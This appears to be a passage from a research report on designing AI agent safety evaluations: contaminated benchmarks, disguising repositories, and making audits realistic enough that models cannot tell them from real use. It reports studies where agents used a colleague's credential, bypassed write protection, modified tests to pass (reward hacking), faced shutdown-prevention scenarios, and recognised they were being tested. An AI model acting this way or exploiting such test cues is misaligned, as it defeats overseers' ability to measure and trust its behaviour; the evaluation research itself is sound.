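An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and researchers made the final decision, judging 200 (27.4% of all 731) to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Some tests demanded details that the task description didn't mention, and some descriptions left out a requirement. Other tests were so lenient that incomplete fixes passed, and some descriptions pointed to the wrong behavior. The 445 unflagged tasks didn't get these reviews,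 so the true number could be higher.

Familiarity with a project can be more useful on broken tasks, because a model that remembers the project may supply the exact name a test requires, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done with Django's edit_only parameter. By the time of the audit, the best model had passed 80.3% of the public set, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests, lucky guesses and memory could all have contributed.

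Differences in task quality can produce a score gap between public and private sets. OpenAI's percentages cover the public tasks, and outsiders can't check whether the commercial ones are better or worse. Morph reports that Scale AI released a validated public set of 642 tasks in September 2026. If the commercial set has not had the same checks, comparing scores on the two sets would be less fair than before.

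Safety scenarios can break in similar ways. If a private project doesn't install properly, the agent may give up before it reaches the credential, and the run will count as safe. Faulty private scenarios could then hide a real effect of familiarity.

### Building matched sets

Private seeds are scarce, so the builder should start with them and look for public seeds that match. In the running example, the procedure could be:

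1. For each private repository, find a well-known public one in the same programming language, with a similar number of files and similar tests and documentation.
2. Write the same type of task for both, such as a bug fix that changes about 20 lines in two files.
3. Add the same hazard to both. The colleague's credential should be equally far from the faulty file and equally useful for checking the fix.
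4. Run recall tests on both repositories. A pair is useful only if the model shows familiarity with the public repository and not with the private one.
5. Run a harmless version of each task, and discard pairs in which one side is broken or much harder.
6. Run the safety scenarios with the same model version, tools and step limit, then compare the scores.

The builder should choose all the pairs before looking at the safety scores, to avoid keeping only the ones that show the expected result. For each run, the builder should again record whether the agent opened the file with the credential.

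Even careful matching may leave differences between public and private seeds. Public projects often have instructions for outside contributors, while a startup's team may share such knowledge only in conversation. Recent public seeds are a useful third group because their documentation is more likely to resemble that of older public seeds. If scores are lower on both recent public seeds and private seeds than on older public ones, the gap is less likely to be due to peculiarities of private code.

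The builder can also test a model whose published training data excludes the well-known repositories and their copies. If that model shows the same gap, the public scenarios are probably just easier to handle safely.

### How many scenarios the comparison needs

The number of scenarios needed in each set depends on the two safety scores, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

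The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For scores of 80% and 70%:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

Smaller gaps require many more scenarios:

| Public score | Private score | Scenarios needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | about 60 |
| 80% | 70% | about 290 |
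| 80% | 75% | about 1,090 |

In the running example, the margin on the 20-point gap between 90% and 70% is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 120 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 80) ≈ 0.11

A margin of plus or minus 11 points leaves the size of the difference unclear. If the true scores were 80% and 70%, a comparison with groups of this size would detect the difference only about 36% of the time. Reducing the margin to 5 points at the example's rates would take about 460 scenarios in each group.

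Running the same scenarios repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. Vrdoljak and colleagues calculated how much their scores would vary if they ran the test again. The margins were 0.4 to 1.9 points with the same 100 tasks and 3.3 to 5.5 points with a different but comparable set of 100, so most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks.

Writing more scenarios from each repository helps less than adding repositories. If each repository supplies m scenarios and their results have a correlation of r, the required number of scenarios grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten scenarios per repository and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the builder would need about 550 scenarios in each set instead of 290.

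For matched pairs, the calculation uses the pairs with different results. Suppose that in 150 pairs the agent is safe in both scenarios 100 times, only in the public one 30 times, only in the private one 12 times, and in neither 8 times. The gap is (30 − 12) / 150 = 12 points. If b and c are the two kinds of mismatch and n is the number of pairs, the margin is:

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 1.96 × √(42 − 18² / 150) / 150 ≈ 0.08

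Treating the two sets as unrelated would give a margin of about 9 points, so pairing hardly improves precision here. Its main benefit is a fairer comparison. Pairing helps precision more when two models attempt exactly the same scenarios, since a hard scenario then tends to affect both.

### What secrecy costs

Few safety evaluators both keep scenarios private and publish enough about them to allow this kind of comparison. AgentHarm discloses the size of its private test set and the number of behaviors behind the benchmark, and AgentFairBench reports that some of its items are unpublished. These policies keep the finished items private but don't protect the seeds behind them. AgentLens comes closer, since some of its scenarios draw on usage data that was never public. No safety evaluator appears to have published scores on matched sets of public and private seeds.

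Readers can't inspect a secret set, so they need a fuller description of it. An evaluator can usually disclose the number of seeds, their languages and sizes, the types of hazard and the share of harmless tasks that agents complete. The evaluator should also state who ran the test, which providers processed the scenarios and on what terms. Vrdoljak and colleagues also release 24 complete tasks with their graders and results, so others can check the method on a sample.

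Making every scenario private would remove familiarity as a source of error but make other errors harder to find, since a sample won't reveal every fault. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because it could read all 731 public ones. If the whole benchmark had been private, people outside Scale AI would probably still be relying on its scores. In the running example, familiarity raised the overall score by 12 points, and a fault rate of 30% could distort a safety score just as much.

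Most builders would do better to publish the larger set and keep a smaller, matched one private as a check. If the two scores are close and the sets are large enough to detect an important gap, the public score is probably usable, and anyone can try to reproduce it. If the scores differ, an independent auditor could examine the private scenarios under the same confidentiality terms as the builder. Outside checks are easier with recent seeds than with private ones such as a startup's code, which may have to stay private indefinitely. The builder can publish scenarios based on recent seeds once the current models have been tested, if the source's license allows it, because those seeds will soon be too old for testing the next models anyway.

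## Rewriting a real repository so that the model no longer recognises it

Private and recent seeds are scarce and hard to match with older public ones. A builder can instead disguise a well-known repository by changing its names and appearance but not what the software does. Chen and colleagues' method for this, SchrodingerRepo, lowered the success rate of every model they tested on SWE-bench Verified. Nobody appears to have used it on safety scenarios, where the rewrite would also have to preserve the hazard.

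### Four ways to disguise a repository

SchrodingerRepo first rewords the task. One model paraphrases the bug report, reorders its information and drops details that the fix doesn't need. A second model checks that every requirement is still there and restores anything missing, and an engineer reviews the result.

Next, the software renames the project's files, folders, classes and functions. It splits each name into words and replaces each word the same way throughout the project. If QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite, for example, "Query" also becomes "Ledger" in the project's other names. The new names keep the old capitalization and underscores. The software leaves Python's own words and names from outside libraries unchanged, because the code depends on them.

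The software then reorders the functions and classes within a file, and the methods within a class. Some have to stay in sequence; for instance, in Python a parent class must come before any class that inherits from it. The software maps these dependencies and picks a random order that respects them.

Finally, a coding agent rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, with the bug still in it.

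Chen and colleagues reordered and rewrote only the files that the developers' fix had changed, because processing whole repositories would have cost too much. In the other files they changed only the names, so a model that knows a project well might still recognize it. A random number determines the new names and order. The researchers made three versions of each task and averaged the results.

### One command through the translator

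The renaming doesn't alter the files on disk. A translator between the agent and the repository converts names in both directions. In the Django task described earlier, the bug concerned methods with names like `get_FOO_display`. The agent saw the folder `django/db/models` as `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models`, and the pattern `get_%s_display` as `render_%s_label`. Suppose it has come across these names and now wants to find the code that creates the methods:

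1. The agent enters `grep -rn "render_.*_label" working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/`, which searches the folder for matching text.
2. The translator leaves `grep` and its options alone and converts the names, giving `grep -rn "get_.*_display" django/db/models/`.
3. The search runs on the real files and finds a line in `django/db/models/fields/__init__.py`.
4. The translator converts the result, so the agent sees a line containing `render_%s_label` in `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py`.

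The agent's edits go through the same conversion. The translator records which replacements have come up during the run and reverses only those, which reduces the risk of converting an ordinary word that the agent chose. After the run, the software compares the final files with the originals and produces a patch in the original names, which the benchmark's usual tests can score.

### Checking that the task is still the same

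For the reordered and rewritten versions, Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests before giving the repository to an agent. They kept a version only if every test that had passed before the changes still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. This excluded versions that broke the software or accidentally fixed the bug.

For each of the four changes, human reviewers also compared 100 randomly chosen tasks with the originals and confirmed that both versions had the same bug and gave the agent equivalent information.

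These checks can't show that the model no longer recognises the project. A builder could test for recognition by showing the model some of the disguised code and asking which project it comes from, or by repeating a recall test on the disguised code.

### What the disguise did to coding scores

The table shows the success rate of three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and how many points each change took off.

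| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (success rate) | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded task | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| New names | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| New order | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten code | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%. This is the largest drop the paper reports, and the smallest is 6.0 points. It isn't directly comparable with the others because Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks that showed the strongest signs of prior exposure in the paper's staged-hint experiment.

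Renaming had the largest effect on all three models in the table, and rewording the task had almost none. Paraphrasing only the task description therefore probably does little to stop a model from recognising a familiar repository.

With all four changes, the models took 62% to 116% more actions and processed 2.4 to 3.6 times as much input. Of GPT-5.4-mini's extra actions, 42% were file reads and 33% were searches, while the largest share of DeepSeek's, 31%, were small checks on the code. In the running example, more reading would make an agent more likely to open the file with the colleague's credential, and more checks might give it more reasons to use the database.

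Chen and colleagues also tested models on 144 questions about three projects from SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about repositories. On the rewritten repositories, GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7 and it took 18% more actions. DeepSeek's score hardly changed (73.0 to 72.4), but it took 43% more actions. A builder who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the rewriting made no difference to DeepSeek.

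### The control on newer issues

To check whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini on the 110 newer tasks, from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench.

| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 older tasks | 110 newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, original | 46.8% | 17.3% |
| Success rate, disguised | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| Change in actions | +76% | +8% |
| Change in input tokens | +255% | +22% |

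If the translator had garbled commands or the rewrites had broken the software, performance on the newer tasks should have dropped too. The control makes such faults an unlikely explanation for the drop on the older tasks.

The unchanged success rate on the newer tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. The model solved about 19 of the 110 tasks in each version. If its success rate had fallen by the same proportion as on the older tasks, the drop would have been about 4 percentage points, or four to five tasks. The margin of error for comparing two unrelated samples of this size is about 10 points. It is probably smaller here because both versions contain the same tasks, but a 4-point drop could still have gone unnoticed.

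The difference in actions is more persuasive, but the newer tasks were also much harder for the model, which failed 83% of them even with the original names. An agent that can't solve a task with either set of names may give up after a similar number of steps. A fairer control would compare the newer tasks with older ones that the model finds equally hard. The other three models had no control using newer tasks.

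### Do unfamiliar names simply make navigation harder?

Agents can struggle in a rearranged repository for reasons other than memorization. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the repositories of SWE-bench Verified harder to navigate without changing what the software did. It routed imports through chains of extra files, renamed the file that needed fixing, placed lookalikes near it, and moved constants into separate data files. The average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. This resembles the pattern that Chen and colleagues found, so lower scores and more exploration aren't enough to establish memorization.

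Names also carry meaning for a reader who has never seen the project. "QuerySet" suggests a set of database results, and "LedgerSuite" suggests accounting software. According to research cited in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), people also find code harder to understand without meaningful names. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an experiment in which misleading names hurt models' analysis of code more than random strings did. A plausible but wrong replacement such as "LedgerSuite" could therefore be worse than a meaningless one.

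Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, found evidence for both explanations. They asked models to predict the output of short programs from coding competitions. When they replaced the names with strings of similar-looking characters, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 68.7%, although this didn't change what the programs did.

They then gave the programs new inputs with different correct outputs. With the original names, GPT-4o still answered with the old output 13 times. This fell to 5 with the confusing names, and to 2 with misleading ones, such as "compute_max" for a function that adds numbers. A program's difficulty can explain a wrong answer, but not why that answer matches the published output for a different input. In the main experiment, misleading names had barely affected GPT-4o's accuracy (82.3%), so renaming can weaken recall without making the task much harder.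 However, these counts are small, and DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on these programs.

A builder can get better evidence by combining the disguise with a separate measure of familiarity. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, tested seven models on original and transformed versions of two sets of Java bugs. They compared each drop in performance with the probability the model assigned to the original text, and concluded that the two measures together are stronger evidence of leakage than the transformation alone. With a closed model, a builder could use recall tests instead. Familiarity is the likelier cause if the disguise changes behavior mainly on seeds the model can recall, while harder navigation is likelier if the change is equal across all seeds.

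For GPT-5.4-mini, familiarity probably explains a good part of the extra work on older tasks, because the newer tasks needed so little. It is unclear how much of the 11.2-point drop familiarity explains.

### Renaming can change a safety score by itself

In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) renamed tools in three safety benchmarks but kept the attack, the harmful action and the scoring rule the same. They measured the attack success rate, so a lower number is safer.

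Agent Security Bench gives the agent malicious tools, many with suspicious names such as DNSPoisoning. Replacing these with neutral names such as DNSConfiguration raised the attack success rate from 36.7% to 48.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 20.9% to 34.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In MCPTox, where the original names are neutral, adding threatening ones lowered GPT-5-mini's rate from 32.0% to 21.0%. But harmless names of the same length and format lowered it by 8.5 points, so most of that effect didn't depend on the threatening words. In AgentDojo, threatening names changed the rate by only half a point.

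Names can also affect the code that agents write. In *NameTrap* (2026), six coding agents produced the targeted security flaws in 11.8% of cases on average after random renaming, and in 6.6% after neutral renaming.

None of these experiments measured familiarity, but they show why a disguised safety test also needs the control on newer seeds.

Other researchers rewrite safety scenarios to change the risk but leave the source recognizable. *AURA-Eval* uses minimal rewrites to add or remove a safe way of fulfilling the user's request, and keeps every recorded agent step word for word. A reviewing model then checks that the pair is consistent and that the change worked. *AgentBoundary* (2026) turns a harmful task into its closest harmless version, and into one that looks routine but is still harmful. The rewriting model must list any part of the harmful action it dropped in the second version,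 and the list must be empty. *ATBench* (2026) builds safe and unsafe variants from the same outline, and people check every label. A builder could use these checks on a disguised repository.

### A proposed procedure for the credential example

The builder should disguise the repository before adding the hazard, though nobody appears to have tested this approach. The model can't recognize a credential that the builder invented, so the credential doesn't need to be disguised.

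Suppose one of the 120 well-known repositories belongs to an online shop, and the bug is in its order search. The two versions could look like this:

| Part of the scenario | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty file | orders/query.py | parcels/ledger.py |
| Credential file | orders/local.env | parcels/local.env |
| Database that the credential opens | orders_db | parcels_db |
| Owner | Maria, a colleague | Maria, a colleague |
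| Permission in the request | "Use only the test account." | "Use only the test account." |
| Warning in the credential file | "Maria's login. Ask her first." | "Maria's login. Ask her first." |
| Possible harm | Access to customer records | Access to customer records |

The permission needs particular care because SchrodingerRepo's rewording step removes details that the bug fix doesn't need. An agent can fix the order search without reading "Use only the test account", so the rewriting model might delete that sentence, which would change the test. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code on pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorized. Claude Code took unauthorized actions in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% of runs without it.

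A warning in the repository can also change what an agent does. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested whether agents would bypass a file's write protection. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely once the project's instructions explicitly banned it, but Kimi K3 continued. The builder should therefore copy permissions and warnings word for word, changing only the names in them.

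The credential must also be as easy to find and use as it was before the rewrite. If the database is renamed from orders_db to parcels_db but the credential's address still uses the old name, the login will fail, and the agent may seem safer than it is. New file names can also change the order of a folder listing, which could move a credential file from the top to below 50 others.

The scoring rule also has to be updated to match the rewritten repository. In the *OSWorld 2.0* task with planted credentials, the hidden check reported a leak because wandb_api_key was still in the published repository. If a rewrite renamed that variable and the check still searched for the old name, it would score the same leak as safe. Searching for the secret value instead avoids this problem.

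Before testing a model, the builder can then check each pair of versions:

1. Run the project's tests. The ones that passed before should still pass, and the test for the bug should still fail.
2. Run three scripted agents on both versions. One fixes the bug without opening the credential file, one opens it and asks Maria for permission, and one logs in without asking. Only the third should count as unsafe.
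3. Give each version to reviewers who don't know which is the original. Ask whose credential it is, what the agent may do, what warnings it will see and what harm could follow. The answers should match apart from the changed names.
4. Repeat the recall test on the disguised repository. If the model still recognizes the project, the disguise has failed.

The scripted agents are adapted from Qu and colleagues, who accept a scenario only if a careless script sets off more of its traps than a cautious one. For the third check, builders can follow the maintainers of *ScopeBench* (2026), who review the task's goal, the limits shown to the agent and the full specification together, because a badly written task can make a permitted action look forbidden, or the reverse. Builders should expect to reject many rewrites. Karamchandani and colleagues had 30 replacement tool names that matched the originals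 in form, but only 10 passed a blind check of whether they still described the same function.

The builder should run both versions on old and new seeds, and record how often the agent opens the credential file and how often it then uses the login. Otherwise, a disguise that only makes the agent search more could be mistaken for one that changes its decisions.

Real rates of misuse may be very low. Lim and Neo tested a similar situation, in which the agent's own credential is rejected and a named colleague's valid one is in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs. A builder would need about 745 scenarios in each version to distinguish a 6% rate from a 3% rate.

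### Disguising a web page

The same approach could work for web pages, though this too is untested. The builder would make a local copy, change the names, dates and figures, and keep the layout and the risk. The builder would also have to change logos, photographs, web addresses and distinctive legal text, since any of them could identify the source.

Suppose a page from a real shop lists a coffee machine for $180, and the user has authorized the agent to spend up to $200. The hazard is a preselected $40 insurance plan, which raises the total to $220. The disguised page could sell a desk lamp for $170 with a $45 plan, so that the lamp alone is still within the limit but the $215 total is above it. If the builder changed the prices at random and the plan cost $20, the total would be $190 and the hazard would be gone.

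Moving every date by the same multiple of seven days preserves the intervals between dates and the days of the week, so a return deadline that fell on a Sunday still does. The insurance box should keep the same position and size, and its wording should be equally clear.

An agent may be more cautious with an unknown shop than with a famous one, even if it remembers nothing about the original page. The builder therefore needs the same control as for repositories, using pages newer than the model's training cutoff. Some of those pages should come from famous shops, or the control won't measure the effect of replacing a trusted name.

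## Weighing realism against prior exposure

A builder could avoid familiar seeds by inventing every project, page and message. Many evaluators still want real material, because a model may recognize an invented environment as a test and behave better than it would in use. The easiest real material to get is public, so the model may already know it. There is only weak evidence, however, of a trade-off between realism and unfamiliarity. Recent and private material can be both realistic and mostly unfamiliar, but it costs more, and other researchers often can't use private material at all.

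### What gives an invented environment away

In Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing one model with another, an auditor model tests a target model. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) write in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that an auditor with too little guidance may create suspiciously convenient tools, return results that look obviously fake or fail to act like a real user.

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to remove these signs. They inspected the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and copied its tools and its way of managing long conversations. A model then summarized real coding sessions from the institute, and the auditor recreated those tasks in the copied setup. Most models did worse than chance when shown a recreated session next to a real one and asked which was the test. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62%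 of the time.

The same setup didn't make scenarios look real when the target had a chance to sabotage AI safety research. Every model that compared these scenarios with real sessions found them more test-like. Real code can make an environment more convincing, but an unusual task will still look unusual. Across all the research scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but acknowledge that the models' awareness of being tested makes this result harder to interpret.

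### How to compute a realism win rate

To compare methods of making tests realistic, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, use a measure called the realism win rate. A judge model reads two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ranks them by realism. The judge knows that one of them is a test. The researcher repeats this with many real transcripts and calculates:

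realism win rate = (comparisons in which the judge ranks the test transcript as more realistic) / (all comparisons)

If the judge compares one test transcript with each of 25 real ones and picks the test transcript 8 times, the win rate is 32%. A judge that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would have a win rate of about 50%.

Simpler measures have known weaknesses. Counting how often the target's output mentions being tested misses any unstated suspicion. A judge can rate each transcript separately, but as a judge, Sonnet 4.5 confidently rated some real Claude Code sessions as tests.

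The win rate depends on which real transcripts the researcher chooses. Kissane and colleagues first used 25 sessions of everyday coding tasks from Kissane's own work with Claude Code. Because these tasks were so ordinary, a judge could often find the test just by picking the riskier transcript. They therefore assembled a second set of 30 transcripts, with 10 coding sessions, 10 chats containing harmful requests and 10 chats with people in unusual or vulnerable situations.

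When the judge compared these real transcripts with each other, it tended to mistake the harmful chats for tests. A safety scenario could therefore score well below 50% even if everything in it had really happened.

### Adding real prompts, tools and code

Kissane and colleagues tested whether real material helps in audits of reward hacking, or getting a task counted as done without doing it. In five scenarios, the target model had to fix a bug and pass a test that included an impossible requirement. The user told the model not to change the tests, and changing them anyway counted as hacking. The auditor either invented the whole environment or could browse a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

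The library raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Across 1,250 comparisons (50 audits, each against 25 real sessions), that is an increase from fewer than 60 wins to about 410. The judge flagged "too clean" transcripts, unrealistic users and artificial pressure on the target less often. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a complicated codebase was harder for the auditor to track.

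Real material helped much less in a scenario where the target learned that a newer model would replace it and had a chance to stop its shutdown. Even with the library, the win rate against the mixed set was near 0%. Rewriting the auditor's instructions to make the situation more detailed and plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it to 19.3%.

One of the reward-hacking scenarios used a real bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. SWE-bench Verified includes issues from Matplotlib, so the target had probably been trained on much of its code. The other four bugs, which involved an HTML table writer, a database library, a test framework and a machine-learning library, also resemble issues in SWE-bench.

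Kissane and colleagues did not test whether the target knew any of these codebases. They suggest that a stronger auditor might have memorized such material in pretraining and so not need the library, though the library still improved realism when they used the stronger Opus 4.5 as the auditor. In the main experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was both auditor and target, so the target had memorized any such material that the auditor had.

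Prior exposure could raise or lower the hacking rate. A target that remembers the real Matplotlib fix could apply it at once and identify the impossible requirement as the cause of the remaining failure. It might then report the faulty test to the user, or treat the fault as a reason to change the test. A recall test on each codebase before the audit would have shown which scenarios this could affect.

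Two further experiments suggest that builders can keep much of the realism without a famous repository. The win rate also rose substantially when the auditor received only the real prompts and tools. When the library's codebases were less relevant to the scenario, realism was only slightly lower, although the auditor was more likely to ignore them and invent its own codebase. A builder could therefore try replacing Matplotlib with a less familiar plotting project before giving up on real code.

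### Continuing a real session

An auditor can also continue a real session, which Lim and Neo call a continuation audit. A model picks a natural point to cut a recorded coding session. The target receives everything before the cut as its own history, and the auditor then plays the user and simulates the tools for up to three more exchanges. Lim and Neo used this method for the test with a colleague's credential described earlier.

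A judge compared 90 of these audits with 30 real sessions. The agent misbehaved in ten of the real sessions, so that misbehavior alone wouldn't give a test away. The audits had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions they came from and 29% for audits that used the same scenarios but invented everything.

The 43% is a useful reference point because it shows how the judge rates entirely real sessions. The audits and their sources differed by 1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 points lower to 1.5 points higher. But the 90 audits came from only 10 sessions, and 92% of the variation in win rates was between sessions. Another 10 sessions could give noticeably different rates, though the gap between source and audit might stay small.

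Lim and Neo did not test familiarity either. Their 100 sessions come from SWE-Chat, a public dataset of coding sessions in public GitHub repositories, and cover 41 of those repositories. Some of the projects may be too small or too new for the targets to know well. But SWE-Chat appeared in April 2026 and one of the targets, Kimi K3, in July, so that model could have trained on the sessions themselves, though three months leaves little time for that.

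Familiarity could also make a continuation less convincing. The auditor doesn't have full access to the real codebase, so it has to guess what some files contain. A target familiar with the repository might notice a wrong guess. Kimi K3 showed no sign of knowing the project but still noticed one invented detail, writing that a made-up file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value".

As a first check, a researcher could run recall tests on the 41 repositories in the existing audits and compare the target's behavior in familiar and unfamiliar ones. The credential scenario produced too few unsafe runs for this comparison, but Kimi K3 made unrequested changes in 31 of 100 sessions in which the user only asked questions. If half of those 100 sessions used familiar repositories, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points. It would be wider after accounting for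 the several sessions that share a repository, so the check could detect only a large effect.

Real sessions also don't guarantee that the agent encounters the hazard. In several credential runs, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credential.

LURE (Ivanov and Africa, 2026) makes a smaller change to the real session. According to Lim and Neo, it replays the session and adds a single safety-related request at the end. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that LURE's tests approach the realism of real user conversations. Adding only one request gives the evaluator fewer chances to introduce a mistake, but it can't reveal behavior that takes several turns to develop. The target may also have been trained on the replayed session or its repository, so a builder should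 check for this, as with any other real seed.

### How far to trust the win rates

The order in which a model reads the transcripts affects its realism ratings. In a test with 10 audit transcripts and 10 real chats, Sonnet 4.5 rated the audits as more realistic 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it read them second. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

Suppose a judge picks the audit transcript 10% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. A researcher who always puts it second would report 50% and might conclude that the judge can't recognize the test. Showing every pair in both orders gives 30%. Randomizing the order, as Souly and colleagues did, gives the same rate on average.

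Even with the order balanced, comparing transcripts in pairs gives different results from scoring them separately. When the same judges scored each transcript separately, no audit had a higher average than any real chat, which predicts a win rate of 0%. When they compared pairs in balanced order, Sonnet 4.5 preferred the audits 28% to 45% of the time, and Opus 4.5 preferred them 4.4% to 7% of the time. It isn't clear which method better reflects how a target would classify its own conversation, as real or a test, while working, since it normally sees only that conversation.

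Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge behind the rise from 4.6% to 32.8%, so the exact level of 32.8% is uncertain. The increase is more believable because the judge compared both kinds of audit with real sessions from the same source, and because two other measures also improved: separate realism ratings and how often the target wrote that it was being tested.

Win rates from different studies are not comparable. Completely invented scenarios scored 4.6% with Kissane and colleagues' judge and 29% with Lim and Neo's. Ahlqvist and colleagues used each target as its own judge, and ordinary Petri audits scored 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 but 1% with GPT-5.5. A weak judge can make almost any test look realistic. Researchers should therefore use the strongest judge they can, also report results for real sessions, and compare methods only when the judge and the real transcripts are the same.

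A judge may also recognize the seed, and none of these experiments checked for this. If a transcript contains a well-known SWE-bench bug, the judge might take the familiar code as a sign of real work, or it might recognize the bug as part of a benchmark. In the second case, using a famous repository would make the test seem less realistic.

### Does a more realistic test change behavior?

The case for real material depends on models behaving differently when a test is easy to recognize. Results so far conflict. In Kissane and colleagues' audits, the library of real material did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked the tests. The rate rose slightly for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the margin of error was large. The judge still identified the more realistic audits about two-thirds of the time, so a target could have recognized many of them too.

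Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found that giving the auditor a real codebase sometimes *reduced* reward hacking. They used pgspot, a small tool that checks database scripts for security problems. Three judge models scored both hacking and realism from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores without and with pgspot:

| Auditor and target | Reward hacking | Realism |
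|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.5 | 4.78 → 1.32 | 6.25 → 7.48 |
| Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.85 → 1.78 | 6.78 → 8.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 → 1.43 | 8.55 → 8.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 | 1.70 → 1.62 | 8.30 → 8.10 |

Hacking fell in both pairs where realism clearly rose. If models behaved better whenever they recognized a test, hacking should have risen instead. We can learn little from the last two pairs, because the targets hardly hacked even without pgspot.

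Slater and colleagues suggest two explanations. The real codebase may make it harder for the auditor to construct a tempting situation, or a realistic project may encourage the target to solve the problem properly. The first would mean the audit had become a weaker test, and the second that the target really behaves better in ordinary work. Replaying the same temptation in a real and an invented project might settle this, but swapping the codebases between auditors wouldn't.

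They chose pgspot, which had 147 stars on GitHub, partly so that the auditor couldn't easily recall it. They did not test whether the target remembered it. When they repeated the experiment with Kissane and colleagues' scenarios and library, hacking fell in three of the four pairs according to their own judges, though not significantly under the original yes-or-no scoring. The drop appeared with both a little-known project and a probably more familiar library, so the target's familiarity with the code is unlikely to be the main cause.

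### More realism without more real material

Ahlqvist and colleagues developed a method called critique refinement, which improves the auditor's messages and simulated tool results one at a time:

1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result.
2. A copy of the target criticizes each draft for anything that looks like a test, and the auditor revises it. The copy then chooses between the old and new versions. Each draft goes through this twice.
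3. The copy compares the four resulting versions in pairs until one is left, and the auditor uses that one.

The method raised the realism win rate for all four targets across almost 150 scenarios:

| Target | Ordinary audit | Critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

These gains required no new codebases or user data, but they required much more computing. To roughly match it, Ahlqvist and colleagues had to extend an ordinary audit from 30 turns to 235. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch of that longer audit had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios.

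The audits also drifted from their intended purpose. The score for following the scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and fell less for the other targets. In the running example, the auditor might make the project more realistic by giving the user easy access to the database. The agent would then have no reason to use the colleague's credential. A builder who uses this method should check that the hazard is still there after every revision.

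More realistic audits drew out different kinds of misbehavior. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests when they appeared gradually within routine work. GPT-5.5 showed less concerning behavior overall, partly because the revised scenarios no longer pushed it toward drastic actions such as emailing a regulator. These changes could be due to the new scenarios as much as to the models' beliefs about being tested.

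Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran targets inside real coding tools, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, while the auditor still simulated command results. In coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Combining real tools with a version of critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every target. A model's training may have covered these tools well, but that isn't seed contamination, because familiarity with a tool doesn't reveal where a particular bug or credential is.

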